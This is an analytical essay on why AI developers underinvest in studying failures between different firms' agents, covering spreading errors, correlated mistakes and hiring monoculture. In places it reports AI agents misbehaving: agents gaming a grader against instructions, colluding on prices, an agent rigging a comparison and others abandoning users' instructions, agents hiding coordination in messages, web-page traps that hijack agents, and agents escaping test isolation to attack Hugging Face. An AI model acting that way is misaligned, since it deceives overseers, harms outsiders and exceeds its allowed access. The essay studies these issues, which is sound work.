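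*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) instead let malicious text spread among language-model agents and counted how many others each agent infected. Most infected agents passed the text to few or no others, while a small number of widely read agents did most of the spreading. In one run with the model Kimi K2.6, 20 of the 23 infected agents traced back to a single source. R fell below 1 later in the runs, as fewer uninfected agents remained. The uneven spread is more evidence against random mixing. A developer with 40% of all agents might protect outsiders very little if the widely read agents run on another developer's model.

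*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) offers some evidence that a developer can study a good deal of this alone. Its method measures how each agent responds to errors in its input, then combines these responses to predict how strongly errors will spread through the whole system. The predictions captured which systems spread errors more than others. A developer can measure its own agent's response by feeding it false claims, without access to a rival's agent.

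The test still depends on choosing realistic errors, and other firms' agents produce those. The developer also can't see from its own laboratory which agents deal with each other, and R depends on that as much as on the chance of acceptance. For cascades, then, the premise holds better for the size of the damage than for its cause, because a developer can find the weakness in its own agents but can't tell how far an error will spread once it gets out.

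### Failing together without contact

The harm from correlated failures depends on how often systems fail on the same cases. If two systems each fail on a share p of cases, and their failures are independent, both fail on p² of them. Otherwise the probability that both fail is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where the correlation ρ is 0 for independent failures and 1 for systems that always fail together. With p = 5%, both systems fail on 0.25% of cases if they are independent and on about 2.6% if ρ is 0.5. A hospital that uses a second model to check the first might expect one case in 400 to defeat both, when the true figure is one in 38.

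Each model still fails on 5% of cases, as its developer claims. A developer that tests only its own model can measure that model's failure rate, p, but not the correlation between the two models' failures, ρ. Correlated failures therefore support the premise more clearly than cascades do, even though the systems never interact.

### How similar models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, using data from two leaderboards. HuggingFace's leaderboard supplied answers from 349 models to about 12,000 questions, and Stanford's Helm supplied answers from 71 models to about 14,000. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace, where most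 questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

These percentages can't be used as ρ in the formula, because ρ describes how often two models fail on the same question. Kim and colleagues started from questions that both models had failed and measured how often their answers matched. That match rate matters most when one model checks another, because the check can reveal an error when the two wrong answers differ but not when they are the same.

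In another test from the same study, twenty models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these differences was about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings, which affect both models' differences and make them look more alike.

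More recent models also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right 80% of the time would be right over 99% of the time.

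Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate the problem. All 37 models in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) got the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong. On one of these, every model chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of the 37 did. Such agreement may mean that the models share a misconception or that the answer key is wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and the closer ones would tempt any capable reader. Their data don't cover open-ended work, where agents make many decisions in a row.

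### Why different developers' models might err alike

Hammond and colleagues suspect that different firms' systems fail alike for three reasons. Few firms can afford to train a leading model, so many products are built on the same one and share its faults. Developers also train on largely overlapping data, so a mistake that is common in the data can end up in all their models. Finally, they may train on text generated by other developers' models, which could pass errors between models that never interact in use.

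Shared components explain part of the pattern. On HuggingFace, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while agreement rose by about 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Buying from two developers therefore gives less protection than it seems to, particularly if both models are accurate.

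It is harder to explain why accurate models make the same mistakes. They may have learned from the same data, or they may fail only on the hardest questions, where one wrong answer seems especially plausible. The products may also be linked in ways that are not public. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

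Anyone with the models' answers can detect shared errors, and Kim and colleagues worked largely with answers that were already public. But tracing the cause of a shared error may require training data from several developers. Each developer can inspect its own data but not its rivals', so even one that wanted to remove the error might not learn where it came from.

### Why firms choose the same model

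Variety among models could protect everyone who depends on them, yet each firm may have good reason to choose the model the others use. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how choosing the same model can leave every firm worse off. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

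Sharing a ranked list hurts whichever firm hires last, because that firm has to take the runner-up. If it made an independent list and its favourite differed from the other firm's, that favourite would be better on average than the runner-up on a shared list. Kleinberg and Raghavan state the precise conditions under which this is true. They prove that whenever those conditions hold, there is some level of accuracy at which both firms prefer the algorithm but would do better if neither used it.

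For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to any employer, and rankings of them follow the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely when a firm does its own ranking, and 0.46 times as likely when the algorithm does it. The firm then ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

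| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own ranking** | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 6.18, compared with 6.21 if neither did. This loss occurs without any unusual event, whereas planting a single crop does its damage when a disease arrives.

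The loss in the example is only about half a percent, and it disappears if the algorithm is much better than the firms' own judgement. With a perfect ranking, each firm would get 7.5 on average. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much value a hiring market of this general kind can lose and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Other markets may behave differently.

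A hiring simulation that Kim and colleagues ran with real language models supports the theory but also qualifies it. Among the markets that used language models, employers did worst when they all used the same one. They did best when each used one of several companies' latest models. Those models err more alike than a random selection does, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

The effect on applicants was mixed. When 20 firms using different language models each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. When each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better if all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. The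 people who gain most from variety are those whom a shared model would reject everywhere.

Developers have a clear reason to make their models more accurate but little reason to make their models' errors differ from those of rivals' models. In the earlier example, where ρ is 0.5, two developers that both cut their failure rates from 5% to 4% would reduce joint failures from 2.6% to 2.1%, and every customer would notice the improvement. Halving ρ instead would reduce joint failures to 1.4%, but a customer who uses only one model would notice no change. If the more accurate models also became more alike and ρ rose to 0.7, joint failures would increase to 2.8% despite the lower failure rates.

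Customers who use one model to check another have a reason to pay for variety, but to choose a good pair, they need to know which models fail on the same cases. A leaderboard that reports only each model's accuracy doesn't show this. Kim and colleagues urge leaderboard operators to track correlations between models continuously, using the test answers they already collect.

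## Why one developer gains little from studying these failures

A developer will pay to study a failure if it expects to save or earn more than the study costs. According to the second premise, developers can rarely expect this from studying cross-developer failures, because most of the benefit goes to other people. The private share, which is the part of a project's total benefit that goes to whoever pays for it, varies with the kind of failure. It is likely to be small for collusion and shared mistakes, where the developer's own customers gain little from a fix, and larger for errors that spread, where those customers are among the victims.

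### An early statement of the premise

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sort safety research by how many people and AI systems it deals with. In single/single delegation, one person or institution gives tasks to one system, while in multi/multi delegation, many people or institutions give tasks to many systems. Most technical work on catastrophic risk had dealt with single/single delegation, but Critch and Krueger do not expect the single/single case to last. Once a developer has a powerful system that does what one user wants, the developer can make money by selling copies, and other research groups have reason to build their own.

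Critch and Krueger give an example of how harm could arise without any one developer being responsible. One group runs a system that manages machine-learning projects online and lacks an ability that would make it dangerous. A second group publishes an algorithm that provides it, and the first group's system starts using the algorithm. Both groups may have had commercial reasons to carry on even if some of their members saw the danger. Critch and Krueger compare this to countries that keep emitting carbon, and call the build-up "AI pollution". They also quote the researcher Jason Matheny, who wrote in 2007 that a person who pays to reduce the risk of human extinction gets no perceptible benefit from it.

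In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a forum post from November 2020, Critch expected companies to fund work on making systems robust in unfamiliar conditions, because they can't sell products without it, and work on learning people's preferences, because advertisers need it. He expected research on avoiding side effects to remain neglected, especially "multilateral externalities", his term for harms to outsiders that several parties cause together. One of his reasons was that harm is easier to punish legally when one party is responsible. He summarized his view most plainly in *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview. He thought human extinction was most likely to come from externalities among competing AI systems and their owners, a problem that industry's incentives don't naturally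 cover.

But Critch expected industry to pursue some research on groups of agents. He scored each research area from 0 to 10 for neglect and described the scores as entirely subjective. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents together by trial and error, a 4 for 2020 and forecast a 0 for 2030, because he thought companies would want it for deploying fleets of interacting machines. A company that owns the whole fleet is harmed when its machines get in each other's way, so it has its own reasons to study the problem, just as Anthropic had reasons to look into the conflict among its agents. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on who owns the agents and who suffers the harm, not just on how many agents there are.

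Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Critch's post. He argued that if AI systems reliably serve the people and organisations that use them, they can take part in markets, firms and democracies, which already deal with conflicts between people. Each developer's ordinary work for its own customers would then solve much of the problem, and it would matter less that the developer gets only a small share of the benefit. Critch replied that giving everyone more effective agents doesn't automatically make society healthier, and might hasten a destructive outcome.

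The pricing experiments support Critch on this point. Many of the agents that kept prices high served their sellers well, so more loyal agents would not have helped buyers. Christiano could answer that competition law exists to protect buyers in such cases, and he did want people to improve such institutions in anticipation of AI. But a competition authority can't write good rules for pricing agents until someone has funded and carried out research on how they behave together.

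### The older argument about research

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gives three reasons why private firms spend too little on research. Research is risky, and firms can't fully insure against failure. A firm can keep only part of the value of what it finds. And a finding costs the same to produce however many firms use it, so any price above the cost of passing it on will deter some users who would have benefited. Arrow expected the shortfall to be greatest for basic research, whose results are used mainly in further research.

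Suppose tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. Arrow explains that for the discoverer to capture the full value of this finding, a patent would have to let them charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance, everyone who goes on to test related metals, and everyone who benefits from those later discoveries. No workable patent law could do this. Findings about AI agents would be just as hard to charge for. If a developer found a set-up that makes pricing agents compete harder, every rival could copy it and anyone could build on it in later experiments.

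Selling the finding directly is also difficult, because a buyer can't tell what information is worth without seeing it and has no need to pay after seeing it. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) adds that even a failed negotiation tells the would-be buyer that a reputable seller thought the discovery worth offering. A developer that offered its rivals a report on how their agents mislead its own would be telling them where to look. The problem extends beyond basic research. Firms also copy improvements to products and processes that others have paid for, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998).

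The economist Richard Nelson argued similarly in 1959 that society gains more from basic research than whoever pays for it does, so private funders spend too little on it. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson still agrees with most of this but no longer thinks of basic research as detached from practical use, because much of it starts from practical problems in computer science, medicine and engineering. For example, William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley then worked on the theory to find out why, and won a Nobel Prize.

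Firms pay for some basic research, especially when it explains something about their own products. Failures between different firms' agents are a practical problem of this kind. Arrow and Nelson's theory predicts that developers will do too little research on these failures, but not that they will do none.

How far a developer underinvests in this research depends on how much of the benefit it captures. Lumen Learning's *Why the Private Sector Underinvests in Innovation*, a textbook chapter, reports that inventors typically receive one-third to one-half of an innovation's total economic benefit. The share is probably smaller for research on cross-developer failures. An inventor can charge customers for a better product, but much of the benefit of this research is preventing harm to people who aren't the developer's customers, such as the patient in the ambulance.

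### Four developers and one project

In a hypothetical market, four developers supply 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of all AI agents. A research project would cost $15 million and prevent $100 million of expected harm. Without the project, the developers would bear only $20 million of that harm, in proportion to their shares, through lost customers, refunds and lawsuits. Everyone else would bear the other $80 million.

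Under Paul Samuelson's 1954 rule, a public good is worth supplying if everyone's benefits together cover its cost. The benefits are added because one party's use of the good leaves no less of it for the others. Here they total $100 million, nearly seven times the cost. The table shows each party's gain, and what changes if the developers would bear only $10 million of the harm.

| Who gains from the $15 million project | Gain if developers bear 20% of the harm | Gain if developers bear 10% |
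|---|---|---|
| Developer with 40% of agents | $8 million | $4 million |
| Developer with 30% | $6 million | $3 million |
| Developer with 20% | $4 million | $2 million |
| Developer with 10% | $2 million | $1 million |
| All four developers | $20 million | $10 million |
| Everyone else | $80 million | $90 million |

No developer will pay for the project alone, since even the largest would spend $15 million to save $8 million. If the developers bear 20% of the harm, they could come out $5 million ahead by sharing the cost. Splitting it by market share would leave each of them better off, the smallest by $500,000. But the smallest would save $2 million without paying anything if the other three funded the project, and they would still have reason to, because together they would save $18 million. If the developer with 20% of the agents also dropped out, the remaining two would save only $14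 million, less than the project costs, and it would fail.

If the developers bear only 10% of the harm, the project would cost them $15 million and save them $10 million, so they would have no reason to fund it by themselves, however well they cooperated. Outsiders have to put in money whenever the developers' share of the harm is below 15%, the point at which their combined savings equal the cost. If the share is higher, a funder might only have to help the developers reach an agreement.

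The developers' share of the harm is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. It might be well below the line for collusion and above it for errors that spread. In the earlier example of a spreading error, the cautious developer's own agents would have made about 41% of the mistakes that its training prevented in the tenth round. But its customers get that benefit first, and the developer keeps only what it can recover from them through higher prices or longer contracts. If it recovered half, it would keep about 20% of the total benefit.

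The cost of the research matters just as much. If the project cost $5 million, either of the two largest developers would gain by paying for it alone, though each would prefer that the other paid. Lee's experiment with mixed markets used less than $40 worth of model output, so having only a small share of the benefit wouldn't stop a developer from running a test of that size. The premise applies to projects that cost more than any one developer would gain but less than everyone would gain together (between $8 million and $100 million in the example). A multi-year study with its own staff and a realistic simulated market could fall in that range.

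A developer can also do a little research instead of none. Suppose spending x million dollars prevents 20√x million dollars of harm, so that $25 million prevents $100 million and $100 million prevents $200 million. The next dollar prevents 10/√x dollars of harm. By Samuelson's rule, spending should continue until the next dollar prevents one dollar of harm, which happens at $100 million.

The largest developer saves only 8 cents for each dollar of harm averted, because it bears 40% of the developers' 20%. It stops when

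0.08 × 10/√x = 1,

which is at $640,000. Once it has spent that much, another dollar would save the second-largest developer only 75 cents, so the other three spend nothing. All four acting together would spend $4 million. The largest developer's small budget still averts $16 million of harm, so the first research in a new field can be very good value even when its total is far too low. It also means that a developer's willingness to fund some research is no evidence that it will fund enough.

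### How often different developers' agents meet

If agents meet at random, the chance that two of them come from different developers is one minus the sum of the squared market shares. In the example this is

1 − (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.70.

Seventy percent of encounters are between agents from different developers. Only 16% are between two agents from the largest developer, and only 1% are between two from the smallest. A developer that tests its agents only against copies of themselves therefore misses most of the encounters they have in use. In a market with four sellers, like those in Lee's experiment, the chance that the agents come from more than one developer rises to 96%.

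Real encounters are unlikely to be random, since contacts tend to cluster. If half of all encounters were between agents from the same developer and the rest were random, 35% would be between agents from different developers. These percentages are the share of encounters in which a cross-developer failure could occur, and most of those encounters may go well.

The pattern of encounters also affects who bears the harm. The example divided the developers' losses by market share, which makes sense for an error that can spread to every developer's agents. Suppose instead that a failure can happen only when agents from two different developers meet, and that the two developers split their loss equally. Of every 100 random encounters, 70 are between different developers, and 48 of those involve the largest developer. It therefore bears 34% of the developers' losses instead of 40%, and its gain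 from the project falls from $8 million to $6.9 million.

### When one developer is large enough to pay

The main exception to the premise is Mancur Olson's "privileged group", in which one member gains enough to pay for the whole project. A developer with 80% of all agents would save $16 million from the project, so it would pay the $15 million alone and its rivals would get the results for free. It would need a 75% share to recover its cost. AT&T's ownership of Bell Laboratories may be a historical example, because AT&T then dominated the American telephone business and could expect to use much of what the laboratory's scientists found.

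However, the exception works poorly for failures that occur only between different developers' agents. A developer with 80% of the market takes part in nearly all of those encounters, but only on one side of each. If the two sides split the loss equally, it bears at most half of the developers' $20 million. A $10 million gain doesn't cover the $15 million cost, so even this developer would not pay. Developers as a group would have to bear at least 30% of the total harm before any one of them would pay. With an 80% developer and a single rival, different developers' agents would also meet in only 32% of encounters, so there would be less harm to avert.

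Size gives a developer more reason to study cascades, because a dominant developer's agents pass errors to each other as well as to outsiders. Much of the harm it would pay to prevent would therefore fall on its own customers.

Arrow gives another reason to doubt that a dominant firm will do the research. A monopolist that invents something gains only the increase in its profit, so an invention that raises its profit from $60 million to $100 million earns it $40 million. An inventor who licenses the same invention to a competitive industry could earn the full $100 million if the cost saving is large enough. Similarly, a developer that already has most of the customers can't win many more by advertising safer agents. Arrow's comparison leaves out the difficulty of keeping an invention to oneself, and he concedes that a monopolist may find this easier.

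A developer may also benefit from this research through its other businesses. Google sells advertising and runs a search engine as well as developing Gemini, so unreliable agents could cost it money in several ways. Its share of the research's benefits may therefore be larger than its share of agents.

### Secrecy and patents

A developer could try to keep more of the benefit for itself by keeping its findings secret or patenting them. Arrow points out that secrecy is hard to maintain, because using information productively reveals at least part of it and employees take what they know to their next employer. When secrecy works, the developer has more reason to pay for the research, but fewer people benefit from it. For example, if only one firm knows how to stop its agents from passing on false claims, other firms' agents will keep passing them on.

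Patents can cover more than early economists expected. Nelson admits that in 1959 he wrongly assumed that nobody could patent scientific findings. He describes a patent on an antibody that recognises stem cells, which also claimed any other antibody that recognises the same molecule on their surface. In effect, this gave the holder control over the molecule. Nelson worries that the holder of such a patent can decide who can do further research, and he notes that some holders have shut out competitors this way.

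Restricting who can use a safeguard between agents can defeat its purpose. A message protocol that checks claims against their source gives its inventor's agents little protection if other developers' agents don't use it. The inventor could charge a small royalty, and might earn a good return if customers or regulators insisted on the protocol. But a high royalty would slow adoption and so reduce the protection the inventor's own agents get.

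A developer gains most from keeping a finding secret when it helps the developer's agents gain an advantage over a rival's, as DeepSeek's did over Gemini's in Lee's experiment. A developer that learned how to do this reliably could sell its model to more shopkeepers and recover the cost of the research, but buyers would gain very little. Secrecy may therefore lead developers to spend more on studying how different firms' agents interact without producing much of the research that would protect the public.

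### One good study, but safeguards from everyone

Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that public goods differ in how people's contributions combine. Only the best contribution counts for a "best-shot" good, while the smallest one decides the result for a "weakest-link" good. His example of a weakest link is a low-lying island where each resident builds a section of the sea wall, and the water comes in over the lowest section however high the others are.

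Knowledge about agents' failures is close to a best-shot good, since one good published study can serve everybody. If all four developers in the example paid for the same study, they would spend $60 million on findings they could have had for $15 million. Still, a single study is rarely enough in a new field, and other teams need to repeat tentative results like Lee's. Arrow also argues for trying many lines of research at the start, when nobody knows which are promising, and dropping the weaker ones as evidence comes in.

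Safeguards may be a weakest-link good, consistent with Shekkizhar and colleagues' conclusion that a group of agents is only as reliable as its least reliable member. Suppose the study from the example is finished, and building its recommendations into their agents costs each developer $3 million, regardless of the developer's size. The developers avert the $100 million of harm if all four do this, and none of it otherwise.

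The smallest developer would gain $2 million from the safeguards but pay $3 million for them, so it refuses. The other three then have no reason to go ahead, although the four together would have gained $20 million at a cost of $12 million. If the other three notice the problem, they could cover the smallest developer's $1 million shortfall and still come out $8 million ahead.

Free riding is less tempting with a weakest-link good when everyone gains about the same amount from it. A resident who builds a low section of the sea wall floods their own house too. But developers differ in size, and some may lose little when their agents mislead others.

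Not every safeguard works this way. In the earlier example of a spreading error, one developer with 40% of the agents stopped the growth alone. Developers can also make their agents less dependent on other firms' care. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) recommends borrowing from modern cybersecurity, where systems refuse access by default and don't trust anyone automatically. An agent built this way would treat each message as possibly false. Its owner gets most of the protection, so a developer can charge for it, much like an ordinary product feature. But an agent that trusts nobody will be slower and less useful to deal with.

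Other failures may be harder to prevent than the sea wall comparison suggests. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe security among agents as "non-compositional", meaning that agents can each be safe alone but form an unsafe system together. In such a case no single agent is at fault, as with the two cars that blocked the ambulance, so raising the least careful developer to the standard of the others would not help. Someone has to study how the agents behave together, which no developer's own safety standard covers.

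The benefits of such a study would also be hard to see. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, agents can hide their coordination in messages that look harmless even to someone who reads all of them. A developer that prevented this could have trouble proving it to customers, and so would find it hard to charge more. Many of the threats the researchers describe have not yet been widely observed, so a manager who proposed the research could not point to money the company had already lost.

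## What developers have studied, and what moved them

A developer that saves little by preventing cross-developer failures might still study them for other reasons. Its customers may want agents that deal well with other agents, a scandal could damage its reputation, or a regulator could require tests. The third premise is that these reasons are not enough to compensate for the small savings. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published experiments on groups of agents since 2024, which contradicts part of this premise, but each developer used only its own models.

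### The count in 2024

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on reducing the risk of large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published from January 2022 to July 2024. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best. The largest category, with 31 papers, was about using human feedback to train models. Another 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. None was mainly about multi-agent safety, the category for risks from interactions between AI systems.

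Delaney and colleagues warn that this zero understates the companies' work. Their search missed Melting Pot, Google DeepMind's set of test scenarios for cooperation among agents, partly because the title of one paper on it contained none of the search terms. Google DeepMind also had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and senior figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation. The count also excludes research the companies didn't publish. But the category covers any interaction between AI systems, including systems from one developer, so research on cross-developer failures would have been even rarer.

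Delaney and colleagues did not expect AI companies to gain much more reason to study multi-agent safety, and thought progress might be slow unless governments, philanthropists or universities paid for it. Finding no papers on the subject would not have justified this forecast by itself. They also found no papers on controlling untrusted AI systems, which means preventing harm from a model even if it is inclined to act against its developer's intentions, but they made no such forecast about that research. Google DeepMind had endorsed it by 2025, according to *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025).

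The forecast about multi-agent safety was based on the companies' incentives. When a single system fails, it is clear which developer to blame, but when several fail together it may not be, so a developer's reputation is less at risk. Unclear responsibility also makes it hard to write effective rules, so regulation gives developers less reason to do the research. The only incentive in favour of the research was that agents that cooperate well are worth more to customers. Delaney and colleagues left the companies' values out of the analysis. All three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks, but it wasn't clear how that would affect which topics they chose to research, and they might become more profit-driven as the stakes grew.

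### Experiments on developers' own agents

Google DeepMind researchers have since written about groups of agents directly. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents with different skills rather than in a single system. For example, one agent could produce a financial report by having others find company filings, extract the figures and analyse the trends, even if none of them could write the report alone. They point out that most safety methods assume one powerful system, and that people may not notice when a network of weaker ones has become just as capable.

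Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: rules for the markets in which agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The layers work well together only if they tend to fail at different times, so models that make the same mistakes could weaken several layers at once. Another Google DeepMind paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), suggests that high-risk industries may need to test agents in a sealed-off economy before releasing them. Such an economy could include several developers' agents if the developers agreed to send them.

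*AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, catalogues the ways an attacker can use a web page or document to mislead an agent that reads it. One of its six types, the systemic trap, makes many agents react together. An attacker could publish a signal that sends similar agents after the same scarce resource at once, or split a harmful instruction into harmless-looking pieces that become dangerous only when several agents combine them. Franklin and colleagues call systemic traps more theoretical than most of the others, though Franklin wrote on X that every type has a documented proof of concept, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI*. The catalogue is not specific to any developer's models. Like *Distributional AGI Safety*, it sets out a framework and does not test different developers' models together.

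Google DeepMind has also run an experiment with 100 agents, all running its own model Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *Import AI 472*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The agents had 71 mathematical problems to solve, and their instructions forbade cheating. They could post on a message board, message each other privately and read every accepted solution in a shared library. In 57 minutes they correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a way to trick the automatic grader. The trick spread through the library, and over the next 27 minutes the agents used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

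Only 14 of the 100 agents used the trick, including five that hesitated at first. Another 24 refused and protested, but they couldn't remove false solutions or punish cheaters, and nobody monitored the channel they used to report the problem. The other 62 never noticed the trick. Some of the five hesitant agents gave in after cheaters took problems they were still working on. The same pressure could arise between developers if agents trained to follow the rules kept losing work to a rival's agents that broke them. An experiment with only Gemini agents can't measure how often that would happen.

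Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a broader set of experiments, from August 2026. It includes the conflict over rewriting a Python program and adds figures for how it ended. The models were all versions of Claude, from the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to the newer Mythos 5.

| Task | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding security flaws | 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects | Agents on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws |
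| Building a computer game | 10 to 80 agents worked together for 12 hours | Older models' changes often conflicted, and few went into the finished program |
| Sharing a job queue | Agents competed for limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate | In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117 |
| Setting prices | Three to eight sellers had the same costs | With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round; without one, they matched prices to the penny |
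| Spotting a liar | One agent relied on four scripted informants, one of which sometimes lied | As the lying increased, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% correct and the Sonnet models fell to 62% |
| Pooling facts | Groups of four each held part of the evidence, in 400 runs per model | Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and other models' groups 17% to 36% |
| Following conflicting instructions | Three agents had to rewrite one program in different languages, in 120 runs per model | 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce; most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 runs ended by force or not at all |

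Several of these experiments grew out of Anthropic's own use of agents. It already scans open-source software for security flaws by giving each agent a separate part to search, and wanted to know whether agents that cooperate would do better. Cooperating agents running on Mythos Preview found about ten flaws per million tokens (the units of text a model processes), compared with about three for agents working separately. About half of the flaws the cooperating agents found were outside the parts that Anthropic had told the separate agents to search, and within those parts the two methods were about equally efficient. But the two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so a company that used both would find many more than with either alone. The experiment with conflicting instructions followed a similar conflict that Anthropic had seen in real use.

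Usefulness explains the pricing experiment less well, since a developer gains little by exposing a flaw that makes sellers money. Outside testers may have drawn Anthropic's attention to the flaw. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated business. Anthropic's staff may also have thought the question important. Google DeepMind has joined a funding call for outside research on multi-agent safety. Values may therefore matter more than Delaney and colleagues allowed for, at least when the research is cheap.

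### Joint products

Research on a developer's own agents can be a joint product, meaning that it has both private and public benefits. A farmer who drains a marsh to plant crops also rids the neighbours of mosquitoes, and will do so even if they pay nothing. Similarly, a developer that trains its agents to spot sources that deliberately give false information improves the product for its own customers and makes it harder for errors to spread through everyone else's agents.

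Joint products can attract a sponsor to a project that would otherwise have none. The largest developer in the four-developer example would not spend $15 million to save $8 million, but it would if the same project also earned it $8 million from agents that work better together.

However, the developer will design the project for its own private benefit. Suppose it can test its own agents together for $10 million and expects to earn $12 million from what it learns. Including rivals' agents would raise the cost to $15 million but the earnings to only $13 million. The developer leaves the rivals out, because it makes $2 million without them and would lose $2 million with them. A funder who wants rivals' agents included doesn't have to pay for the whole project, since the developer would prefer to include them if it received more than $4 million for doing so.

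When a developer leaves rivals' models out of its research, the public's loss depends on the kind of failure. Tests with the developer's own agents can reveal a good deal about cascades. Anthropic wrote the lying informants' reports itself, so it could learn how easily Claude is misled without using a rival's model. A rival's agents might make subtler errors than those in the scripted reports, but training against the reports should still help.

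Testing copies of one model together can overstate or understate the risk of collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends mixing models from different providers, because similar agents are more likely to arrive at the same high price without discussing it. If so, Anthropic's all-Claude market would overstate the danger. But in Lee's experiment, Gemini and Claude sellers colluded more with each other than with copies of themselves. Anthropic's result is good evidence that Claude agents can collude, but not of how they will behave among other developers' agents.

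Correlated failures are the hardest to study this way. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their shared code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents running another developer's model might or might not have chosen it too. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly than its own did, partly because they "won't all be Claudes", but how much less depends on how similar the developers' models are.

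Developers' private interest in cooperation also weakens when the agents serve competing customers. In several runs with conflicting instructions, agents on Mythos 5 settled the dispute by testing which language made the program run fastest. The agent working in Rust considered which measures would look neutral but favour Rust. The other two agents then accepted the Rust version and abandoned their users' instructions. A company that owned all three agents would probably welcome such a settlement. But if each agent belonged to a different company, two of the three would have paid for an agent that gave up. Their developers might respond by making their agents more stubborn, which would help each customer against the others but make conflicts harder to end.

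The record since 2024 shows that developers will study groups of agents without outside funding, but not that they will do the same for groups that mix different developers' agents. Cost can't fully explain why the experiments left out rivals' models, because Lee's mixed markets were cheap to run. Rivals' models were also available, since OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's. Developers may have run mixed experiments without publishing them, or may be starting with the agents they know best. Still, we would expect this lack of published results if mixed tests brought a developer little private benefit.

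### Blame and the Hugging Face attack

The strongest sign that reputation can influence a developer's behavior comes from a failure that was easy to trace. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

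METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents were taking part in a test of their hacking abilities and should have been isolated from one another. Instead, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

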